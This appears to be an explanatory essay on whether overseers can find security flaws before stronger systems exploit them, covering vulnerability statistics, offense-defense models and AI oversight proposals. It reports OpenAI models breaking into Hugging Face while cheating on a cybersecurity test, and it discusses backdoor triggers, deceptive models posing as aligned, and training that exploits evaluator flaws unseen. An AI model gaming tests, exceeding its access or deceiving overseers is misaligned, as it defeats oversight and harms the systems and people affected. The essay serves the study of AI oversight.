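# Whether security flaws can be detected before they can be exploited as capability grows

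## What the claim says and where it comes from

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids, such as handing over private data or running a stranger's commands. Defenders try to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Who finds a flaw first also matters for AI safety, because some plans for supervising advanced AI assume that an overseer slightly weaker than the strongest system around will notice a dangerous flaw before that system can exploit it. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI system, and must notice the flaw so that someone can fix or guard it. Software is a natural place to test this assumption because people of very unequal skill have hunted the same flaws there for decades, and AI systems of unequal skill now do so too.

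### The life of a flaw

A flaw starts as a mistake by whoever wrote the code, human or AI. It can sit in a product for years before any searcher (a person, team or AI system that looks for flaws, for whatever purpose) finds it. Often the first sign is an input that makes the program crash. Security researchers call such an input a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real but doesn't give anyone control of anything. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of a machine or the data on it. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit takes more work for some flaws than for others, and much of the disagreement about overseers depends on how much work it usually takes.

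Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker, sometimes through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such reports. They can also keep quiet and use it, or sell it to someone who will. Even if they keep quiet, another searcher may find the same flaw independently. Once the maker knows about the flaw, it can write and publish a fix, but the flaw stays open on each machine until its owner installs it. The time between publication and installation is called the patch gap. An attack can come at any point in this process, including long after the fix is published.

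A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists yet, or an attack that uses such a flaw. An N-day is a flaw that the maker has disclosed or fixed but that remains open on systems without the update. Jonathan Greig (2026), a reporter for the security news site The Record, uses "zero-day" only for flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to the research group Epoch AI (2026), they chained together at least three previously unknown flaws, so the case seems to fit either definition of a zero-day.

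Most public counts of flaws rely on the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw a number that everyone can use to refer to it. Numbering authorities, typically the maker of the affected product or an outside security research organisation, assign the numbers. MITRE, the American non-profit that acts as the authority of last resort, does not publish a record while a flaw is still private. But a finder can request a number from the maker or MITRE before then, as the coordination centre CERT/CC explains in *What is CVE?*. The date on a record is therefore the date of publication, and the finder may have discovered the flaw much earlier.

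Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,223 new records in the catalogue in November 2026, against 3,009 in November 2025. The total for January to November 2026 is 106,057, more than double the figure for all of 2025. Some changes in these counts reflect changes in recording practice. When the Linux project became a numbering authority in February 2024, it began numbering thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for that year and the next. The catalogue also leaves out flaws that searchers have found but not disclosed. Anthropic reports that its Project Glasswing, an effort to harden important software with AI, has alone identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and as of late May 2026 not all of the flaws its model had found were public. Because the public record mostly lacks the date a flaw was first found, anyone who wants to know who found it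 first has to work around that gap.

### What an overseer has to do

People who expect an overseer to "detect" a flaw may mean any of four abilities, which require very different amounts of skill. One is finding a flaw unaided, with no hint of where it is or whether it exists. Another, usually far easier, is recognising a flaw when someone points it out. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discusses an extreme example, which he credits to his colleague Paul Christiano. An AI system behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a single multiplication, but no one could find the pair when Hubinger wrote. A tester who would recognise the trigger immediately if shown it could therefore test the system indefinitely without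 finding it.

Noticing an attack in progress is another skill. A defender may see data leaving a network at an odd hour and cut the connection without learning which flaw let the attacker in, or may know all about a flaw and still miss an attack that uses it. Getting the flaw fixed depends only partly on the overseer's ability, because the maker has to believe the report and write a fix that works, and then the owners of the affected systems have to install it.

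The claim about overseers requires that they find flaws unaided and that a fix or guard is in place in time. Evidence that a model can confirm a flaw someone has shown it is only indirectly relevant. The same is true of evidence that a model can detect an attack already under way, though this may help limit the damage.

### The claim in months

Two thresholds make the claim exact. A flaw's detection threshold, d, is the lowest capability at which a searcher with a given budget and access finds that flaw. Its exploitation threshold, e, is the lowest capability at which such a searcher builds a working exploit for it. Capability has no natural unit, but the calendar can supply one. Let d be the month in which the strongest systems that might use the flaw become able to find it, and e the month in which they become able to exploit it. The overseer trails those systems by g months, the capability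 gap, and so becomes able to find the flaw in month d + g. Reporting, fixing and installing then take T months. The flaw closes in month d + g + T, and the overseer is in time only if that month comes no later than e. Rearranged:

e − d ≥ g + T

The left side is the margin that the flaw itself allows. The right side is the delay on the defenders' side.

Suppose a flaw has a margin of two months (e − d = 2), the overseer is one month behind the strongest systems (g = 1), and a fix takes three months (T = 3). If the strongest systems can find the flaw in month 10, the overseer can find it in month 11 and the fix is in place in month 14. The exploit becomes possible in month 12, so the fix is two months late, even though the overseer found the flaw a month before anyone could exploit it. Closing the capability gap would not be enough, because the fix would still arrive in month 13. Cutting the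 fixing time from three months to one would be just enough, with the fix in place in month 12.

The gap can also be negative, if the overseer has a stronger system than any attacker. Anthropic aimed for something like this in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find flaws autonomously. It gave trusted partners access so that they could harden their software before attackers had anything comparable. With a four-month lead, the flaw in the example is closed in month 9, three months early.

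The inequality treats capability as one number and ignores differences in budget and access. A system may read source code very well but build exploits poorly, and a searcher that is weaker overall may be especially good at finding one kind of flaw, so no single value of g holds across all flaws. An overseer with the source code and a month of computing time also has a different detection threshold from an outsider with only the finished program and an afternoon. Strictly, then, d should be the overseer's threshold and e the attacker's. If a single searcher does both jobs, e will not normally fall below d, since building an exploit requires finding the flaw first, but e could fall below d if the overseer and attacker are different searchers.

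The thresholds can also change over time. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes an exploit easier to build while most systems still lack the update. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google whom Greig quotes, thinks attackers may now find it more efficient to have AI tools compare patches and product versions than to look for new zero-days.

Some flaws can be exploited from the day the code is released, rather than only after capability grows. If a company ships new code with a flaw that attackers and overseers were both capable of finding and exploiting a year ago, overseers can catch it in time only by checking the code before release.

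### Every flaw, most flaws or enough flaws

How much evidence the claim needs depends on how strong it is. If the claim is that overseers find every dangerous flaw before attackers exploit it, one documented counterexample refutes it. A claim about most flaws is much easier to support, but less reassuring than it sounds. Reporting on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Greig says 141 flaws were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Epoch AI counts 56,911 new records in the same eight months. The two organisations count slightly differently (for August, Google has 10,740 disclosures and Epoch AI 12,252), but the proportion exploited is about one in 400. Overseers could therefore have found more than 99.7 per cent of the flaws first and still missed every one that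 attackers used. The true number of exploited flaws is probably higher, since nobody can count attacks that went unnoticed.

People planning AI oversight mostly need overseers to catch enough flaws, early enough, to prevent disaster. This neither follows from the claim about most flaws nor requires it. The July break-in at Hugging Face took a chain of at least three flaws, and closing any one of them might have blocked that route. A defence can therefore miss many flaws and still hold if attackers need several at once, but even one remaining flaw can defeat it if that flaw leads straight to something irreplaceable. So the claim about enough flaws depends on what other defences lie behind the first and on what counts as a disaster, and the inequality includes neither.

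### Where AI alignment relies on it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Writers in the field apply the language of security to judgement as well as code. Christiano treats an AI system, or a human judge, as a policy, which is a rule that turns inputs into behaviour. Some inputs make a policy behave badly, meaning that it fails to do even roughly what its users want. A trick, a threat or a bug in the interface could do this to a human judge. A system trained intensively to win human approval is likely to home in on these inputs, and a system that learns to imitate a human will share the human's weaknesses.

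Christiano proposes to reduce such weaknesses through "security amplification". He measures a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly. This is a better measure than the share of random inputs that are bad, because an adversary does not choose inputs at random. A one-in-a-trillion bad input is harmless if nobody can find it, but serious if an adversary can find it easily. The measure is in effect the attacker's threshold for detecting a flaw. It also implies little gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it, since anyone who has found a bad input and can send it to the system already has an exploit.

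The procedure starts from a policy that answers in about a second. It runs that policy many times, over perhaps a day, to build a slower policy that is much harder to attack. Developers then train a fast system to behave like the slow one, and repeat. Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Ten rounds that each double the difficulty make an attack 1,024 times as hard, while ten rounds that each add only the original difficulty make it 11 times as hard. The starting policy must already be fairly secure, and the procedure probably can't fix one that fails on ordinary random inputs.

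Christiano suggested meta-execution for the amplifying step, in which many copies of the policy handle small pieces of the input and no copy sees the whole. Suppose the policy fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If each copy sees one word and passes on an abstract description of it, the full phrase may never appear to any of them. The attacker then has to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and the copies vary their wording at random to make that harder. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.

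Christiano wanted this to work without anyone discovering the phrase, partly because the adversary may be smarter than the defender. To that extent, security amplification is an attempt to do without early detection, since it makes a successful attack harder instead of relying on the overseer to find the flaw. But it removes only the weaknesses that came from the human at the start, and developers have to deal separately with any that the learning process adds. The training step in each round also needs an overseer who knows everything the learner knows about the quality of its own actions, a requirement he calls informed oversight. He does not offer security amplification as protection for that overseer, and someone still has to notice what the learner is doing while it learns.

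Hubinger would give that job to an older model that developers already trust. He sketched the scheme in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a longtime critic of Christiano's plans, and set it out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Training produces a long series of models, each a small step from the one before. Developers amplify a trusted model from earlier in the series, for instance by letting a human consult it at length, and have this stronger combination inspect the newer ones. Let r be the smallest number of steps after which a new model could deceive the amplified old one into accepting it when it should not. The inspection has to come before r steps have passed. With r = 100 and a trusted model from step 1,000, the latest safe moment is step 1,099. The overseer then runs a binary search through the 99 models since step 1,000, halving the range each time, and needs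 about seven checks to locate the point where unacceptable behaviour came in. Training restarts from just before it. (The search presumes that bad behaviour stays once it has appeared; a fault that came and went could slip through.)

In the inequality's terms, r is the margin and the number of steps between inspections is the capability gap. Fixing time is short because developers can discard a bad model before anyone depends on it. The scheme assumes, as Hubinger stated in the exchange, that training moves slowly and continuously enough that the amplified version of some previous model can always oversee the current one. He said he would be fairly surprised if future methods turned out otherwise, though Wei Dai thought learning might sometimes happen in jumps.

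Smooth progress would let developers keep the gap small by inspecting often, but it would not be enough by itself because it does not make the margin large. If a harmless model can become able to fool its overseer in a single step, developers have to inspect it after every step, and Hubinger expects each inspection to require a lot of resources.

Hubinger makes the overseer's task easier in one respect, since the overseer does not have to find the flaw. It begins unsure about every model and makes a fatal mistake only if a bad model convinces it that all is well. Withholding approval is much easier than finding a hidden flaw unaided, but good models must then be open enough to inspection to earn approval without losing much performance. Hubinger regards the existence of such models as the most critical condition of the approach. Writing as evhub (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding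 of corrigibility*, he had already explained that watching behaviour would not be enough, because verifying how a model behaves means testing every input, whereas an overseer can verify a property of the model's internal mechanism by inspecting the model. An overseer's detection threshold for flaws of this kind therefore depends on its tools for looking inside models as well as on how capable it is.

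## The case that overseers find flaws first

Optimists argue that defending software is easier than attacking it, so an overseer can find flaws first even if it is somewhat weaker than the attacker. In terms of the inequality, they expect the margin e − d to usually be wide enough to cover both the capability gap and the time a fix takes, and they expect continued search to leave fewer and fewer flaws to find. The argument has four premises, and its proponents rely on different ones.

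### Four premises

An overseer who finds a flaw can report it, but an attacker who finds one still has to build an exploit that works despite the system's other protections. Anthropic made a similar argument in March 2026, after its model Claude Opus 4.6 had searched the Firefox browser for flaws in collaboration with Mozilla, the browser's maker. Finding a flaw had cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. The company said defenders had the advantage because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

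Layered defences make attacks harder. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Firefox runs each website inside a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays the page with another in the sandbox. Fixing either flaw breaks the attack, so an overseer who fixes a random half of each kind leaves only a quarter of the possible pairs usable. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that AI models' attempts to get round some of these layers failed.

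Defenders also see more and can start earlier. The maker of a closed program has its source code, the text that programmers write, while outsiders normally have only the finished product. The maker can search new code before releasing it, when no attacker has a copy and flaws can be fixed without users having to install an update. Anyone can read the source code of an open project such as Firefox, so its developers' advantages are the head start and their knowledge of the code. The head start shrinks if they publish new code before searching it.

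The third premise is that once users have a fix, no attacker can exploit that flaw against them, not even one far more capable than the overseer who reported it. Mozilla sent most of the fixes from Anthropic's search to hundreds of millions of users in a single release. Developers can also partly automate the checking of fixes. Anthropic built tools that tried to trigger the original flaw again after each proposed fix, then ran the program's ordinary tests to make sure nothing else had broken. The patch gap, when a fix is public but has not yet reached users, weakens this premise. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed a freely downloadable model using such fixes to exploit Firefox flaws.

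Finally, a fixed body of code contains a fixed number of flaws, and each sound fix leaves one fewer. Attackers and overseers are looking for the same flaws, so an overseer who keeps searching should eventually find every flaw worth attacking, even if attackers were ahead at times. But real code keeps changing, so overseers also have to remove flaws faster than programmers add them. If a team starts with 1,000 flaws and removes 50 a month while programmers add 20, none will be left in just under three years. If programmers add 60 a month instead, the total will keep growing.

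### How more searching can help attackers, then defenders

Even if searching does find every flaw, defenders may be worse off for a long time before then. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out why. They asked what happens to a conflict when both sides invest more in it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe start with the example of two armies facing each other across a long border. When both forces are small, the attacker can mass its troops where the defender's line is thin. At first, doubling both forces gives the attacker more troops to send through the gaps. But the border has a limited length, so a large enough defending force can hold all of it in strength. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

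In their model of software, the defenders' systems contain N flaws. The attacker spends effort A on looking for them and the defender spends effort D, in units that each yield one find on average. The attacker's success, S, is the number of flaws that it has found and the defender has not, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call zero-days. Its expected value is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, capped at the total number that exist. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Multiplying the two assumes the searches are independent, so the defender is no more likely to have found the attacker's flaws than any others.

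If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, each flaw the attacker finds has an 80% chance of being unknown to the defender, so the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. The table applies the formula to more cases.

| Defender's effort | Attacker's zero-days, equal effort | Attacker's zero-days, double effort | Effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
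| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | impossible |

With equal effort, the attacker does best when each side can find half the flaws. The attacker then holds a quarter of the total, or 250 zero-days in a program with 1,000 flaws. Most of what the attacker finds is new to the defender until that peak, after which the defender has found most of it too. The early part of the curve is consistent with security researcher Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that defensive searching barely reduces an attacker's supply if two searchers rarely find the same flaw. In the table's first row, the defender's effort reduces that supply by only a tenth.

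The third column is encouraging for a weaker overseer. A defender who finds flaws at half the attacker's rate does much worse in the middle of the curve, but still ends with nothing left for the attacker. However, the formula assumes that a weaker defender is only slower and can eventually find every flaw. If two of the ten flaws were too subtle for the defender to find with any amount of effort, an attacker who found all ten would always have those two left to exploit. The formula has no detection thresholds, so it cannot show whether a less capable overseer would ever reach the end of the curve.

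Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the period, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They report that allowing for correlation or diminishing returns does not change the basic pattern. Correlation helps the defender, because a flaw both sides have found is no longer a zero-day. New code is a more serious complication, but they think defence would have a decisive advantage if tools let defenders find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

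The model also has only one round, so it ignores which side finds a flaw first. A flaw that an attacker used for a year before the defender found it is not counted in the attacker's favor. Fixes are in effect instant and universal. But the attacker is credited with a zero-day as soon as it finds a flaw, without having to build an exploit. The long-run result therefore does not depend on exploitation being hard, and any extra work that exploits require further helps the defender.

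The pattern holds only where a defender can neutralise any single line of attack by covering it fully and can eventually cover them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever cover every path an incoming missile might take, partly because its defensive missiles would get in each other's way. They would expect the attacker to keep gaining if both sides simply fired more missiles. They are optimistic about software because they believe defenders can cover nearly every line of attack.

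Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of better automated tools on software security ambiguous. The tools should help attackers at first, but this could be offset if they lead everyone to the same flaws. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a shorter article for general readers, they describe AI's effect on the balance as "highly uncertain" and allow that their idea may be mistaken. The formula also can't be used to work out how close a real program is to its peak, because nobody knows the program's N.

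### Many eyes

Open-source programmers had long believed that enough searching finds almost every bug. The best-known statement of this belief is in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond, a programmer, was trying to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers built in public, worked so well. He also put the claim more carefully, writing that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone.

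Large groups of searchers find more bugs mainly because their members differ. Raymond concedes that adding people doesn't make the deepest bug any simpler, but it raises the chance that one person's habits and tools happen to suit it. If that is right, a large and varied group of modest searchers can sometimes match one brilliant searcher, which is what a weaker overseer would need. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, corrected Raymond by pointing out that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands and fixes it, and he thought finding was "the bigger challenge". He was comparing finding with fixing, not with exploiting, but if he was right, cheap AI search helps defenders at the step where they most need it.

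Raymond's evidence was mainly that Linux ran reliably for months or years at a time. That is better evidence about ordinary bugs than about security flaws, because users run into ordinary bugs as they work, while a security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker looks for it. Torvalds himself hedged by letting users choose an older version marked "stable" over the newest one.

Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the widely used OpenSSL encryption library, cast doubt on the maxim in 2014 because it had been in public code for over two years. Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* points out that the flaw doesn't strictly disprove the maxim, which applies only if enough people look. But inferring that too few people looked from the fact that nobody found the flaw assumes that the maxim is true. Robin Seggelmann, the developer who took responsibility for the flaw, said that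 he and a reviewer had both missed it. Theo de Raadt, founder of the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, blamed the OpenSSL developers' decision to bypass a memory safeguard that would have helped, which they made to gain speed on some systems. Greg DeKoenigsberg, an open-source executive, conceded that the community had too few people looking in the right places because it assumed that someone would find the bugs anyway.

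AI search addresses part of that complaint, because a model can read the files that no volunteer wants to. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 17-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in the operating system FreeBSD. They infer from this that models can search nearly every important file, including those that people skip because they assume somebody has already checked. Their conclusion opens with Raymond's maxim.

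### What Mozilla and Anthropic expect

Mozilla made the boldest claim in April 2026, when it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Until then, Mozilla said, attackers had the advantage because they needed only one way in. The company's own tools relied heavily on fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes), which reaches some parts of a browser much better than others. Elite researchers found what the fuzzers missed by reading the code. Few people have that skill, so a defender could not apply it everywhere, while an attacker could spend months of skilled work on a single flaw. Mozilla argues that AI closes this gap by making every flaw take little effort to find.

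Mozilla reported that it had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and the model could not. It also reported that an elite human could have found every flaw the model did. Mozilla takes this as evidence that better models will not uncover new kinds of flaw beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in modules they can reason about. It concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

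The observation supports a weaker conclusion, because the comparison would have come out the same way if neither the people nor the model could see a certain kind of flaw. Mozilla concedes a different risk, that AI-written code may outgrow human comprehension and make bugs more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Mozilla also has resources that others lack. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) notes that many open-source projects have small teams and little security staff.

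Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, suggested by 2019 that defenders might one day find and fix every flaw in a piece of software. In April 2026, Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, endorsed Mozilla's conclusion, assuming that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla has since worked towards this. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report a faster release cycle since September and more security fixes in many recent releases. The increase in fixes could mean that searches are depleting an old stock of flaws, but it could also mean that new code is adding to that stock. They also warn that counts of published flaws are a poor measure of security, partly because software makers don't have to assign numbers to flaws they find themselves.

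Anthropic is more guarded about the near future. Carlini and colleagues, writing on the day the company announced Mythos Preview, expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, once the field reaches a new equilibrium. They say the transition will be "fraught", and that attackers could come out ahead in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly. They base their forecast mainly on the history of fuzzers, which helped attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but which defenders now routinely use to protect important open-source software. The parallel is imperfect, since a fuzzer finds crashes and leaves a person to write the exploit, while Mythos Preview can do both. Anthropic also decides who gets its model first, so it can influence whether its forecast comes true.

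Carlini and colleagues make this forecast while weakening several of its usual premises. A month after Anthropic had cited its models' poor exploit-writing as the defenders' advantage, the new model wrote working Firefox exploits far more often, and Carlini and colleagues now call exploit-writing "a mostly mechanical process". The model can also reconstruct plausible source code from a closed-source program, which reduces the maker's advantage in holding the original. And makers had fully fixed fewer than one per cent of the potential flaws the model had found. The remaining long-run case depends on defenders using their resources more efficiently and fixing flaws before new code ships.

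### What the evidence has to bear out

Overseers can be expected to fix most individual flaws before attackers exploit them only if exploiting a flaw takes clearly more capability than finding it, and if fixes reach users before attackers gain that extra capability. If writing exploits is now mostly mechanical, this expectation is doubtful even if few flaws remain.

If overseers can win by exhausting the supply of flaws, they won't need that margin in the end. But they must find flaws faster than new code adds them, and a weaker overseer must be able, with enough effort, to find every serious flaw that a stronger attacker can. Defenders must also use their head start, which the developers around OpenSSL did not. Even if all of this holds, attackers may have more flaws to exploit on the way to the peak than they do today.

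## The case that exploitation comes first

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that a defender can search far harder than an attacker, find thousands of times as many flaws, and still miss the one the attacker uses. Writers on AI alignment have added two arguments that don't depend on how long anyone searches. A stronger system may use methods that its overseer can't recognise, and training may exploit a flaw that nobody has noticed.

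### Paddy and Brian

Anderson imagines that Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender, Brian, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year. Paddy can attack with any one flaw he finds, so Brian can stop him only by finding that same flaw first.

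With a million bugs to stumble on, Paddy finds one about every 1,000 hours, or one a year. For Brian, let M be the mean time to find a given flaw and t the time he has spent searching. If every hour of testing is equally likely to turn the flaw up, the probability that he still lacks it is exp(−t/M). The probability that he has found it is therefore

1 − exp(−t/M)

After a year t/M is 0.01, so Brian has found about 10,000 bugs and has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson gave these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take ten times as much testing. The second edition of his textbook corrects them in the chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*. He also wrote in 2001 that Brian would find Paddy's bug within ten years, but with the paper's inputs the chance by then is 9.5%, and Brian would need 69 years for an even chance. Both corrections strengthen Anderson's case because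 they lower Brian's chance of having found Paddy's bug.

The formula does not include N, the number of flaws, but N matters to the attacker, who finds a first flaw after M/N hours on average. To have an even chance of finding the same flaw, the defender must search for M × ln 2 hours, or about 0.69N times as long. That is about seven times as long with ten flaws and nearly 700,000 times as long with a million. An attacker who has found several flaws is even harder to stop. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of the 2020 edition, Anderson considers a small team of attackers that finds ten bugs a year and a defender who searches for 100 million hours. The defender has about a 10% chance of having found any given one of the ten, and about one chance in 16 billion of having found them all.

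This is compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders eventually win by finding nearly every flaw. Brian has found 1% of them, so he is at the very start of their curve. The table shows what happens if better tools speed up both men's searches by the same factor.

| Speed-up for both | Flaws Paddy finds in a year | Chance that Brian has found a given one | Paddy's flaws that Brian lacks |
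|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 9.5% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

If both sides progress equally, the number of flaws Paddy can use rises for a long time before it falls. Anderson chose his numbers for illustration, so we can't use them to tell which row describes real software. He did consider the possibility that only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need a hundred helpers to find one such bug a year, but Brian's chance of having already found that bug would still be 1%.

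The 1% figure depends on all flaws being equally hard to find. If some are easier, Paddy will probably find one of those, and so will Brian. Suppose Paddy's flaw takes 1,000,000 hours to find on average instead of 1,000,000,000. After 10,000,000 hours, the chance that Brian has missed it is about one in 22,000. Estimating how often searchers of unequal strength find the same flaws therefore requires data.

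Anderson's more general model allows for such differences, but it is not much more favorable to defenders. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), gave each bug its own rate of discovery and asked how reliable a large program becomes as testers find and fix its bugs. Over a wide range of t, the average wait for the next failure after t hours of testing is about t/k hours, where k is a constant that depends on the program's initial quality and the scope of the testing. Testers find the easy bugs quickly, leaving a long tail of hard ones. If k were 1,000, an attacker who arrived after the defenders had tested for 1,000,000 hours could expect to find a new bug in about 1,000 hours.

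Better tools do not change that ratio. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, showed that making every bug easier to find by the same factor leaves the attacker's rate of discovery unchanged, because the defenders will also have removed more bugs. That removal takes time, so an attacker who gets the tools when the defenders do will at first find bugs faster by the full factor, then lose that gain as the defenders search. If the tools are ten times better, the tenfold gain has halved once the defenders have used them for a tenth as long as they had used the old ones, and it has gone after about nine-tenths as long. The general model therefore gives less reason for hope than the table, since equal progress never exhausts the supply of bugs within the range the model covers, and attackers do better than before for a period after each sudden improvement.

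Both models treat bugs as statistically independent, and Anderson saw ways for defenders to do better where they are not. If half of the security bugs are the same kind of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) might remove them all at once. Designers can also make the part of a system that enforces security small enough to search completely, although makers of popular platforms have commercial reasons not to. By 2020 he described a "more modern approach", in which defenders watch for whatever attackers have broken and repair it fast. That may well be good advice for an army, but defenders who follow it are no longer trying to find flaws before attackers do.

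### Routes the overseer does not recognise

Brian would find Paddy's bug given enough centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that more time might not help a defender against a much smarter opponent, because the defender may be unable to find some flaws with any amount of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out this possibility.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a website where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, gives the general form of this argument. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts we don't and can use them to form plans we would not recognise in advance as successful. Someone in the eleventh century would understand a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but could study a sketch of an air conditioner without seeing why it would cool anything, because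 it relies on physics that nobody yet knew.

This is worse for an overseer than Hubinger's RSA-2048 trigger, which a tester would at least recognise if shown it. The eleventh-century householder can see the whole plan and still not realise that it would work. A related article, *strong uncontainability*, notes, however, that no agent could surprise us this way in a formal game of noughts and crosses with no real opponent to manipulate. A computer program is also a formal object, but an attacker can work through the physical machines that run it or the people who use it.

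Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* (2017) makes the comparison with cryptography through a conversation between a builder and a cryptographer. The builder has written a program that guards a password, proved mathematically that it can only answer yes or no, and put the machine in a fortress behind twelve locks. The cryptographer tells him it's probably still easy to get the password out. The proof is correct, but it covers only the content of the answers, and the time the program takes to give them can also reveal information. The builder does not believe that such an attack could work in practice. The cryptographer compares his defences to a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, which an attacker would walk around.

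A system's builder can lose to another human who knows more. Yudkowsky argues that the attacks a design must withstand depend on who is attacking. A bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands up, but a security designer needs a design that defeats every attack the opponent can think of. A more intelligent opponent can think of more attacks, so a system can become insecure even if its code stays the same. Yudkowsky thinks people can, with enormous effort, make it too costly for a major government to read their files over the internet. Against an opponent as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond mice, he considers security unobtainable, and he adds that we would struggle to know if we had it. He therefore wants developers to rely mainly on building an AI that has no wish to harm anyone, rather than on overseers, and to treat containment as a precaution in case they fail.

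The builder trails the cryptographer only in training, but the other examples involve far larger gaps, such as nine centuries of science or the difference between a mouse and a person. Plans that rely on overseers mostly assume a gap of months or a few training steps. An overseer only slightly behind shares nearly all the stronger system's knowledge, so there should be few flaws it cannot recognise. The argument shows that the margin e − d cannot stay wide enough for every capability gap, but not how large the gap must be before the margin becomes too narrow.

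The comparison with cryptography is also disputed. A commenter on the Arbital version of the article accepted that designers should assume a powerful optimiser will optimise very well, and that they may dislike the result. But the commenter found it much more speculative that ordinary training might produce a malicious superintelligence, and thought the article linked the two ideas without defending the link. Yudkowsky replied that training usually instils some goal other than the intended one. He pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures with no explicit drive towards it. A sufficiently advanced system with the wrong goal might deliberately pose as one with the right goal, and developers would then face something like a cryptographer's adversary.

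### Exploitation without an attacker

Yudkowsky's superintelligence and Paddy both deliberately try to defeat a defence. In the online exchange with Hubinger, Wei Dai described how a flaw could cause damage without anyone intending an attack.

Dai argued that overseers who are smarter than a system and can see some of its reasoning may still fail to catch it planning an attack, because there may be no plan to catch. In reinforcement learning, a system produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a line of thought on some unrelated subject happens to trigger a mistake in the evaluator and earns a very high score. Training will reinforce that line of thought. The system is not thinking about the evaluator, so an overseer who reads its reasoning will see no sign of an attack.

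A searcher normally has to find a flaw before exploiting it, but training can exploit a flaw without first identifying it, just by trying enough answers. If one answer in a million triggers the flaw, a person who checks a hundred answers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. A training run that tries 10,000,000 answers will almost certainly trigger it, by the same formula that governs Brian's search, and each time it does, similar answers become more likely. The margin between the two thresholds can therefore be negative, with the flaw already in use before any person or AI system is able to detect it.

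Hubinger called this a real concern but worried more about attacks that the model plans, because he expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the model it produces. Dai answered that an unintelligent process with far more computing power could eventually find every possible attack. Hubinger replied that the process would find them slowly and continuously, so an overseer who inspected the model during training could intervene before an attack was fully developed.

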